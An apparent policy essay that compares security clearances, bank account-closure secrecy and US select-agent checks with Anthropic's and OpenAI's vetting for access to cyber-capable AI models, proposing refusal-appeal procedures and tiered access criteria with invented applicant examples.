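Strictly, *Egan* limited one board's powers under one law. Fisher (2009) points out in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, written for the Law Library of Congress, that the case began as a question about what Congress had intended. But lower courts have applied it widely. In *Dorfmont v. Brown*, for example, a contractor's employee sued over her lost clearance, and the trial court ruled that it had no power to review the decision.

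FAS's *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* describes recurring confusion over whether courts can at least hear claims of unconstitutional discrimination. In May 2026 a government lawyer told an appeals court that judges could not review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason was race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026).

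*Egan* is based on the president's authority over state secrets, which an AI company does not have. The government might still rely on *Egan* if it advised Anthropic to refuse someone Specialized Access and the applicant sued over that advice.

### Suspicions a bank must keep secret

American law forbids a bank from revealing a suspicious activity report or anything that would show one exists. In Britain, an employee who tips off a customer can go to prison. These rules exist because a money launderer who hears about a report can move the money and destroy records.

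This secrecy also harms honest customers. When a bank closes an account after filing a report, a truthful explanation might reveal the report, so staff have reason to give a vague explanation or none. The customer then has no chance to correct a mistake, such as a payment the bank linked to the wrong person.

European law limits the secrecy. A 2014 EU directive gives consumers who live legally in the EU a right to a basic payment account, even if they are asylum seekers or have no fixed address. A bank must open the account or refuse within ten business days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific reason in writing and explain how to complain, unless doing so would breach money laundering rules or endanger national security. Companies, including small penetration testing firms, have no such right.

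In April 2026, Britain strengthened its rules on bank account closures. For new accounts, a bank must generally give 90 days' notice of closure and explain its reasons specifically enough for the customer to understand them. It must also tell the customer how to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. The rules make exceptions where the bank suspects serious crime or where giving an explanation would be illegal.

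The United States has concentrated on limiting the reasons banks may use to turn customers away. In August 2025 President Trump signed an order against "debanking", which means dropping or restricting customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. It told regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a risk in itself, and to look for banks that had debanked customers. The order did not give customers a right to an explanation. Someone dropped because of a secret report may therefore still suspect political bias, and the bank may be unable to say anything that would disprove it.

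### What Coutts wrote about Nigel Farage

The best-known British dispute about a closed account shows how much a bank's file on a customer can add to the official explanation. In 2023 the politician Nigel Farage said that Coutts, a private bank owned by NatWest, was closing his accounts. The BBC reported that he no longer had enough money there to meet the bank's requirements.

Farage then used his right under data-protection law to request the information the bank held about him. The file, about 40 pages long, included minutes of a reputational risk committee that had discussed his political views and said they did not fit the bank's values. It also contained commercial reasons for ending the relationship, since he was about to pay off his mortgage. NatWest's chief executive resigned after admitting that she had discussed his account with the BBC journalist.

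A law firm hired by NatWest later concluded that the closure was lawful and mainly commercial, but that the bank had also considered Farage's political views and treated him badly. Without the request, he could not have challenged the role his views played, and the public would have known only about the commercial reasons. Few refused customers are as famous as Farage, but any individual in Britain or the EU can make the same request.

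### Trying again at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic tells applicants to reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. It may ask for more information before it decides, but it doesn't promise to say afterwards which evidence was too weak. Someone who qualifies only for a lower tier gets that tier. Anthropic can withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

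Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* describes an appeal process for banned accounts. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received about 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). About 11% of appeals succeeded, up from about 4% in the second half of 2024, when there were 1,500 reversals from 36,000 appeals, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). These bans cover every kind of violation, so the figures are weak evidence of the cyber programme's error rate, but they do show that a second review can change many decisions. Anthropic's instructions for the cyber programme mention no such review for refused applicants, only a new application.

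OpenAI's support staff cannot explain or override a failed verification. The weakness of this arrangement became clear in August 2026, when a technical fault at OpenAI removed some approved individuals' access. Users reported in a thread on the company's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, that their approval had vanished without warning.

For some users, OpenAI's instructions for verifying again did not work. One reported failing three times and then being unable to start another check. Another wrote, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), that support had confirmed the fault and told them to reapply, but when they were refused again, said it could neither change nor explain the decision. These are users' own accounts, and the fault may originally have let in some people who did not qualify. But a user who had done nothing wrong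 could not find out which explanation applied.

Other complaints are older or unrelated to the fault. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, support told a security researcher that the process did not allow "retries or appeals". The researcher wrote that Anthropic had approved them immediately and that OpenAI had approved a teammate. OpenAI's current instructions allow another attempt when the system offers one.

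Alenezi's *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC* describes a South Korean user who made more than 100 failed attempts to photograph an identity card. The user then got an electronic passport, but the system no longer allowed the user to start a check, even with the new document, and support would not say why.

A reply in *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a thread about a different OpenAI check, offers one possible explanation. It says that "unable to verify" can mean the account has triggered an integrity flag, even when the identity document is valid. If Daybreak's check works in a similar way, an honest applicant could keep submitting photos of a valid passport when the problem is a flag on the account.

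### What other laws add

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals the right to see their data. When software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them, they can usually also ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. These rights might apply when an automatic pre-check rejects a professional bug hunter, though no court appears to have ruled on access to an AI model.

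A 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice is encouraging for applicants. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data. If a company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

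The GDPR protects people, not companies, so a refused testing firm could not use it to obtain its file. The administrator who supplied a passport could ask for their own data, but the company holding it can withhold some information to protect other people or, under national law, criminal investigations.

American credit-reporting law is narrower. When a business refuses someone because of a report from a consumer reporting agency, it must generally name the agency. The person can then get a free copy and dispute errors. It is unclear whether Persona's identity checks for both AI companies count as such reports. The law also does not require a company to explain a refusal based on its own records. The law probably helps most with the background checks that employers must carry out for Anthropic's higher tiers. An American employer that plans to exclude an engineer because of a report it bought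 must usually give the engineer a copy first.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires some online services to explain restrictions and handle complaints. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers certain features of Claude.ai. The act mainly concerns content that users post or share, so it is unlikely to apply to a refusal to relax a model's cyber safeguards.

### Whether reasons help impostors

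The best argument for keeping the reasons for a refusal secret is that an impostor can learn from them. If Anthropic told a front company that its client reference had failed because the phone number belonged to one of the company's own directors, the company would give a more convincing number the next time it applied. Giving reasons can also expose a source, since an AI company may have learned from a rival, the police or a private Telegram channel that an applicant works with criminals.

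This argument applies to some reasons much more than others. Anthropic already publishes a list of the documents it wants from a testing firm, so telling an applicant that its business registration is less than a year old reveals nothing new. OpenAI already tells users when their plan or security key no longer meets its requirements. Telling an applicant which device or payment pattern looked suspicious would be much more useful to an attacker.

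Withholding reasons also protects less than it seems to when applicants can keep trying. In the invented screening example, a misuser has a 20% chance of passing. If attempts were independent, a misuser who made five would have about a 67% chance of passing at least once, even without being told a reason for any refusal. Real attempts are not independent, but the risk from repeated attempts is still a reason for reviewers to see all of an applicant's earlier applications and compare the answers. A changed phone number or a different description of the same job may reveal more than either application would alone.

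But mistakes are harder to find when a system gives no reasons. Greene could at least answer the allegations about his former wife's friends, because the board had told him about them. OpenAI's users had to compare error messages on a forum to learn that they shared a problem. A company that has to state its reason for a refusal must also decide what that reason is, so it can more easily notice if reviewers are refusing people for lacking an employer when the rules don't require one.

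An AI company should therefore normally give reasons for a refusal, and withhold details only when they would reveal a detection method, a source or another person's data.

### A procedure for refused applicants

A workable procedure would have five parts.

1. **A reason by category.** The notice says whether the problem is identity, control of the organisation, evidence of work, account security, location or suspected misuse. For the first five it also names the missing or doubtful item, where it safely can. If the company is withholding details, it says so.
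2. **A chance to answer.** The applicant has 30 days to correct a fact or send a document without starting again. For the higher tiers, the applicant can also ask for a call.
3. **A second reviewer.** Someone who did not make the first decision, and whose pay does not depend on sales, reads the file before seeing the first reviewer's conclusion. This person can reverse the decision.
4. **A deadline.** The company answers within five working days for the lowest tier and 20 for the others. If it needs longer, a named manager must explain the delay to the applicant.
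5. **An independent reader.** If the company relies on evidence that it won't show the applicant, someone from outside the company reads it and decides whether it supports the refusal.

In the hospital engineer's case, a reviewer refuses the application because nothing shows that the hospital has approved the work. The notice gives this reason, and the engineer sends a letter from the hospital's head of security. An intruder who received the same notice would know to forge such a letter, so the second reviewer telephones the hospital on a number from a public register. A forged letter would fail this check because the intruder does not control that number.

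The workload of reviewing refusals would be manageable. If a fifth of the 5,075 people refused in the screening example asked for a review, and each review took an hour, the work would take one employee about six months. Reviews for the higher tiers would take longer, but far fewer organisations apply for those tiers.

The procedure should be slightly different for someone who already has access. If monitoring suggests misuse, the company should put the standard safeguards back at once. It should then review the case within a day or two, because a firm that loses access in the middle of a test may lose a client. If the company finds that its own technical fault removed access, it should restore access for everyone whose earlier approval was sound, without making them apply again.

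The independent reader is the hardest part to arrange. Anthropic and OpenAI could jointly appoint a retired judge or experienced security lawyer for a fixed term, so that neither company could dismiss the reader over an unwelcome decision. Cases that involve the US government would need a reader with a clearance, and officials might still withhold their evidence. If they do, the company should record that it is refusing access on the government's advice, and tell the applicant if the law allows.

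British courts use a similar arrangement in some national security cases. A special advocate, a lawyer allowed to see the secret evidence, argues for the person affected but generally cannot discuss that evidence with them afterwards. The advocate may therefore miss an innocent explanation that only the person could give. An AI company's reader could reduce this problem by asking the applicant about past employers, old accounts and anyone who has shared their devices before opening the secret file. If the file then links the applicant to an attack through a laptop they sold two years ago, the reader will already know about the sale.

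## Which criteria carry over to AI access

An AI company could adapt most of a bank's customer checks, but it should leave out about half of the thirteen clearance guidelines. It also has to decide how much freedom to give its reviewers. Clearance officials weigh everything they know about a person, whereas the American rules on dangerous pathogens rely mainly on a short list of disqualifying facts.

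### A short list for people who handle pathogens

In autumn 2001, anthrax sent through the US mail killed five people. The following year, Congress passed a law requiring a security risk assessment for anyone who handles "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government lists as dangerous. The parallel with cyber-capable models is close, because vaccine researchers need the same material that a terrorist would want.

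A laboratory first identifies someone with a legitimate need for access. That person sends the FBI a form, a photograph and fingerprints, and gets no access until there is a decision, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual*. FBI analysts then search criminal, immigration, mental health and terrorism records. They look for a fixed set of bars, which Walker and Cassidy (2024) list in *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview*:

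- a conviction or pending charge for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- flight from justice
- illegal drug use
- unlawful presence in the United States
- a formal finding of mental incapacity, or commitment to a mental institution
- citizenship of a country that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless the person is a permanent US resident
- a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces
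- work for a terrorist organisation or for the government of a listed country
- reasonable suspicion, on the part of a federal agency, of terrorism, involvement with a violent group or work for a foreign power.

The analysts do not read credit reports or interview neighbours. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) found that, after an early backlog, they usually finished each assessment within 45 days. By the end of 2004 they had completed 12,982 assessments and barred 72 people, mostly because of felony convictions. Twenty of the 72 appealed, and six won. By July 2024 they had completed 88,536 assessments and barred 500 people, or about 0.6%.

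The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) suggests that the figure is so low because laboratories screen out unsuitable people beforehand, or because the check deters them. The figure could also mean that the list catches very little.

Under eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, officials may also refuse anyone for reasons not on the list if this is "necessary to protect public health and safety". Approval lasts at most three years, and the FBI gets an alert if an approved person is arrested. Laboratories can run their own suitability programmes, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. The government therefore checks the records and leaves judgements of character to an employer who knows the person.

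In 2008 the FBI concluded that the anthrax used in the 2001 attacks had come from Bruce Ivins, a longtime researcher at an army laboratory. The National Academies' *Issues Related to Personnel Reliability* describes the proposals that followed for spotting dangerous insiders before they act. The biosecurity board considered psychological tests, lie detectors, credit checks and interviews with character references. It found little evidence that any of them would identify a dangerous insider, and no objective way to turn the results into a decision. It also feared that they would drive good scientists out of the field. Broader checks might still work, but an AI company that adopted them would burden applicants without knowing whether the checks helped.

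### One hacker under both systems

Between 2005 and 2008, a student repeatedly broke into private wireless networks to test his skills. He said he went no further once he was in and emailed the owners about their weak security. In June 2008, by then working for a government contractor, he applied for a clearance and volunteered all of this, which the government had not known. Rivera (2011), in *ISCR Case No. 08-10804*, granted the clearance because the man had been immature at the time, had since stopped, and had been candid. The decision came about two and a half years after the application.

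He would probably have passed the pathogen list's check within weeks, because nobody had charged him with anything. For the same reason, he would have passed even if he had still been breaking into networks regularly.

Open-ended judgement can tell those two people apart, but it is slower and less consistent than checking records against a list. Two judges may reach different answers from the same records, whereas two analysts using the same list should agree. A guideline unrelated to the job can also decide the case. In Driskill (2026), *ISCR Case No. 24-01209*, the applicant had mitigated the concern about misuse of computers but not those about sexual behaviour, psychological conditions and personal conduct. An AI company that copied all thirteen guidelines could reject a security researcher for reasons that have little to do with hacking.

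A list of disqualifying criteria can be consistent and still unfair. The pathogen rules disqualify people for a felony conviction or a stay in a mental institution, no matter how long ago it was. If applied worldwide, a bar on people convicted of crimes punishable by more than a year in prison would exclude someone convicted under Nigeria's laws against gay relationships, which carry sentences of up to 14 years.

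Both methods intrude on privacy. The list requires fewer facts, but these include fingerprints and psychiatric history. A full clearance file covers most of a person's life, and whoever stores such files has to protect them. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people.

A short list of criteria suits most of an AI company's access decisions, because its reviewers lack the time and investigators to examine an applicant's whole life. Reviewers should have some room for judgement about evidence of an applicant's work and about who controls a firm.

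### Who may run the checks

Any AI company can verify users' identities and check them against sanctions lists, usually through a contractor. Wybitul puts the price of an identity check at under $2 per user.

Criminal records are harder for an AI company to check. No private company can search the FBI's databases as the pathogen analysts do. In the EU, a company may handle data about convictions only where the law specifically allows it, so an AI company would have to find out whether it may ask for a police certificate in each country. An employer often has clearer legal grounds to check its own staff. EU law also gives special protection to data on health, sex life and political opinions. A company would generally need explicit consent to use such data, and consent may not be valid if the applicant has to give it to get access.

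Governments can see much more. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". Just Security suggests that officials could withhold sensitive intelligence and give the company only a recommendation about each employee. The same arrangement would suit customers in Anthropic's highest tier, where the government already takes part in reviews. In the lower tiers, it would give American officials a say in whether security researchers around the world get access, and few of those researchers could see the evidence against them.

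### Verdicts on checks for individuals

The first two rows come from banks and the rest from the clearance guidelines.

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Adopt | Cheap, and makes a ban harder to evade |
| Sanctions screening | Adopt | American companies may not serve people under US sanctions anyway |
| A. Allegiance | Leave out | Most of the world's defenders owe the United States none |
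| B. Foreign influence | Change | Ask who could direct the applicant's work, in the highest tier only |
| C. Foreign preference | Leave out | Meaningless for users who are not American |
| D. Sexual behaviour | Leave out | Weak evidence, severe intrusion |
| E. Personal conduct | Change | Keep the rule against lying in the application |
| F. Financial considerations | Change | Leave to employers, in the highest tier only |
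| G. Alcohol | Leave out | Account security deals with carelessness more directly |
| H. Drugs | Leave out | Same reason, and laws differ between countries |
| I. Psychological conditions | Leave out | Little evidence that tests identify dangerous insiders |
| J. Criminal conduct | Change | Count only recent computer crime, fraud and extortion |
| K. Handling protected information | Adopt | Already covers companies' secrets as well as the government's |
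| L. Outside activities | Change | Ask about work for anyone who buys or sells exploits |
| M. Use of information technology | Change | Count confirmed misuse, and exempt good-faith research |

**Past misuse of computers** looks like the best predictor of the thirteen, because it is the behaviour the company fears. But an AI company can't investigate what applicants say about their past. Asking about every unauthorised entry would catch an honest researcher who admits to breaking into a university network at 19 and miss a criminal who says nothing. A clearance judge can reward candour, as Rivera did, but a company working from a short list of criteria can't. The company should count only what someone other than the applicant has confirmed in the past five years, such as a conviction, a ban from a bug bounty platform or misuse of the company's own service. It should also exempt researchers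 who looked for a flaw in good faith, did no damage and told the owner.

Even this criterion would probably have passed the security professionals who used BlackCat ransomware.

**Mishandling protected information** needs the least adaptation. Penetration testers learn about flaws that their clients have not yet repaired, and someone who has leaked or sold a client's secrets could do the same with what a model finds. The clearance guideline sensibly treats accidents more leniently if the person reported them promptly. An AI company should add that it is not mishandling to publish a flaw after giving the product's maker reasonable time to repair it.

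**Dishonesty in the application** is worth keeping as a criterion because reviewers don't have to predict anyone's character. An impostor has to lie now about a name, a client or an owner, and reviewers can check those facts. Passports and company registers often spell the same name differently, so reviewers should refuse only people who deliberately lied about something important.

Debt is the hardest criterion to give up, because it helps explain why many spies committed their crimes. But an AI company would struggle to check the debts of applicants abroad, and it would be asking independent researchers, whose income is often irregular, to explain every bad year. An employer that runs tests on a power grid has better reason to look at its staff's finances and may notice if they change.

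Blackmail plays little part in recent spy cases, which weakens the best argument for asking about sexual behaviour, that a blackmailer could force a user to hand over access. An AI company's file of applicants' secrets would also be useful to blackmailers. As for alcohol, an automatic lock protects a laptop if a drunk user forgets to lock it, just as it does if a tired user forgets.

The allegiance guideline states that there is "no positive test for allegiance", but it covers one relevant danger, support for sabotage and terrorism. Sanctions lists identify some of the people who provide such support, and the rest would be unlikely to admit it on a form.

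A private company shouldn't judge character under most of these guidelines. The table leaves out six of them and narrows the others to confirmed conduct or to facts about the application. Declining to give an exploit-writing tool to someone who has sold a client's secrets is an ordinary business decision, much like refusing to hire that person as a locksmith. Employers would still judge character in the highest tier, but they know the people concerned, and employment law limits what they can ask.

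### Verdicts on checks for organisations

| Criterion | Origin | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and authority to apply | Banks | Adopt | Exposes invented firms and unauthorised applicants |
| Beneficial ownership | Banks | Change | Ask about control at any shareholding |
| Foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) | Clearances | Change | Keep its questions and remedies, but apply them to all outside control |
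| Vetting of key managers | Clearances | Change | Check the people who add users or approve tests |
| Declared purpose | Banks | Change | Require a list of systems, not a job description |
| Risk rating | Banks | Change | Use it to decide how much to check, not whom to refuse |
| Sanctions screening | Banks | Adopt | Screen owners and managers as well as the firm |
| Monitoring against purpose | Banks | Adopt | Works once the purpose names systems |

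Any ownership threshold can miss the person in charge, so it is better to ask directly who can appoint directors, replace the head of the testing team or see the team's results.

FOCI reviews rightly examine loans, directors and hidden shareholders, but only for foreign influence. Foreignness is a poor test for an AI company with customers in a hundred countries, because nearly every owner is foreign to someone, and the test misses domestic owners who are criminals. The remedies are the most useful part because they impose conditions on a firm instead of refusing it outright. An AI company could write similar conditions into its contract, though it has no inspectors to enforce them.

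Clearance rules require vetting of a contractor's most senior manager, but the chief executive of a large bank will never use the model or choose who does. The closest checks should go to the person who adds users, who could quickly give an accomplice access, and the person who approves tests, who could approve an attack.

Banks tend to misuse risk ratings by dropping whole groups of customers. An AI company could avoid this by asking high-risk applicants more questions and approving them for a shorter period instead of refusing them. It should also be careful with ratings borrowed from banking. For example, the Financial Action Task Force kept Nigeria on its list for increased monitoring until October 2025 based on its judgement of the country's controls against money laundering. That judgement is irrelevant to a Nigerian applicant's skill or honesty in security testing.

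A list of systems is most useful if their owners have consented to the tests. Website owners already prove that they control a domain by adding a short code to its public records. A client could authorise a penetration test the same way, which would be much harder for an outsider to forge than a letter. But an intruder who had already taken over the domain could add the code, and internal systems would still need a letter or a telephone call. The list would also reveal a testing firm's clients to the AI company, which should store it separately and delete it soon after the work ends.

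### Whether monitoring could replace entry checks

There is a reasonable argument for dropping most of these checks and monitoring what users do instead. Monitoring detected most of the attackers in Anthropic's published cases, and some of them would have passed vetting. It also lets providers judge people by what they do with the model, which is fairer than judging them for lacking a certificate.

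This argument mostly holds for the lowest tier. That tier gave attackers very little extra help in OpenAI's August test, so a quick identity check and good monitoring should be enough.

Monitoring alone fails for tiers that allow exploit development, where an alert may come too late. Monitoring also can't distinguish a test from an attack without a list of the systems the user may test, and a company can't enforce a ban for long if it doesn't know whom it has banned. The entry check supplies both the list and the user's name. The best entry checks are therefore those that make later monitoring work, which few of the clearance guidelines do.

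### A set of criteria for each tier

The biosecurity board complained that the pathogen rules applied the same strict controls to agents that differ greatly in danger. The criteria below instead become stricter as the possible harm rises. They use Anthropic's tier names.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations, and individuals for bug bounty work | Organisations |
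| Identity | Live check of the applicant and administrators | Live check of every user | The same, repeated every year |
| Work | A description | A year of work that someone else confirms | A contract or legal duty to test the system |
| Control | Owners of 25% or more, and anyone who controls the firm | Also anyone with a right to see results | Full questionnaire based on FOCI |
| Conduct | Honest application, sanctions screening | Also no recent confirmed computer crime, fraud, extortion or leaks | Also the employer's suitability review and a government records check |
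| Permission | A promise to test only with consent | A list of systems with the owners' consent | Consent that the AI company confirms with the operator |
| Account security | Phishing-resistant login | Also a hardware key or managed device | Also approved network addresses |
| Monitoring | Automatic return to standard safeguards after a serious alert | Also a comparison of targets with the list | Also prompt human review |

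The criteria in the Red Team column differ most from current practice. They allow some individuals, accept evidence other than certificates and include questions about control, but they also require an identity check for every user and consent for every system. Approval should last a year at most, because staff, owners and models change.

A security clearance should not replace any of this. In 2003 the Pentagon asked to exempt 400 people with clearances from the pathogen assessment. An interagency group refused because the law did not allow it. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General later found that the assessment searched several databases that a Top Secret investigation did not. A clearance is good evidence about a person, but it does not show whether that person's AI account is secure.

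### Three applicants

Three invented applicants show where the adapted criteria and the companies' current rules would differ.

| Applicant | Likely result today | Result under the adapted criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught bug hunter in Nigeria | Lowest tier only | Red Team, for public bug bounty programmes |
| Twelve-person testing firm with a foreign investor | Red Team at Anthropic, possibly with no question about the investor | Red Team, once the investor gives up certain rights |
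| Bank's in-house team with contractors | Employees approved; contractors' firms must apply to Anthropic separately | Both approved, after an identity check for each person |

**The bug hunter** lives in Lagos and learned from free videos. Over three years, 12 companies have paid her for 35 reports. She has a passport but no certificates, employer or registered company.

Anthropic would probably give her Defense Access, since it accepts bug bounty hunters and counts their independent research as internal use. OpenAI might approve her for its Blue tier if the programme is available in Nigeria and she can get the right hardware key. Neither company's higher tier is normally open to individuals.

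Under the adapted criteria she could apply for Red Team. The bounty platform would confirm her record, and reviewers would contact two of the companies. Her access would cover only systems in public bounty programmes. These programmes list the systems researchers may test, so the owner's consent is already on record and the monitor can check her requests against the list. In this respect she is easier to supervise than many testing firms.

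Her case also illustrates the objection that certificates favour rich countries. A professional exam priced in dollars may cost her several months' income, to prove skill that her reports already demonstrate. Wybitul warns that relying on credentials that are not available worldwide could exclude legitimate researchers, and suggests manual approval in the meantime. This would take one of the company's reviewers perhaps an hour or two. It need not weaken the check, because a certificate is no better evidence of honesty than a bounty record.

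A bounty record does not prove honesty, since at least one extortionist has claimed to have earned bounties. An applicant's three years of reports to 12 companies would be harder to fake, but limiting which systems she may test matters more than her record.

**The testing firm** is Dutch and was recently credited with finding a software flaw, but it has no accreditation. A fund in Singapore owns 24% of it, appoints two of its three directors and has the right to inspect its technical work.

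The credit meets Anthropic's requirement for evidence, and the published instructions don't require the firm to mention the fund. Anthropic may still ask, and the firm would need a second approval before using the model for clients. At OpenAI, a business check based on the usual 25% threshold would also miss the fund. One large claim could put the twelve-person firm out of business, because the contract with OpenAI doesn't cap liability.

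Under the adapted criteria, the firm would have to declare the fund's powers. The firm would get Defense access at once and Red Team access after meeting three conditions: the fund would give up its right to inspect work done with the model, the director the fund did not appoint would approve every user, and the firm would report any change in ownership. All 12 employees would take a live identity check, at a total cost of less than $24.

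The same conditions would apply to a Dutch investor with the same rights, but not to a Singaporean investor with no power over the firm. If the fund refused the conditions, the firm would stay at the lower tier. Enforcement would be weak. The director could confirm each year that the firm had kept to the terms, but the AI company would mostly be relying on the director's word.

The bank employs 20 people in its red team and regularly brings in eight contractors from two testing firms. It has a current security certificate, and a senior manager approves each test.

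The employees fit Anthropic's rules for in-house teams well, but the contractors do not, because Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. The bank could therefore have to wait for two more reviews, and high demand is making Red Team reviews take longer than the two-week target. In June, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* limited access to "approved internal users" and did not specify whether a contractor working on the bank's own systems counted as one.

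The pathogen rules handle visiting scientists better. A scientist with a valid approval can ask the government to share that approval with another registered laboratory for a set period. If the approval ends, the home laboratory must tell the host immediately. A visitor who will never be able to reach the pathogens needs an escort but not an approval.

On the same principle, the bank could add a named contractor to its own approval for the length of the contract. The contractor would use the bank's laptop and login and test only the bank's systems. Contractors who only read the results would not need access to the model. This would make the bank responsible for people it does not employ, but it already controls the devices they use and the systems they test.

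The adapted criteria would be stricter with the bank's own employees than Anthropic's published rules. Under those rules, 19 of the 20 could use the model without an identity check, including anyone the bank had hired under a stolen name. A live check of all 28 people would take a few minutes each and could help the bank discover such a fraud.
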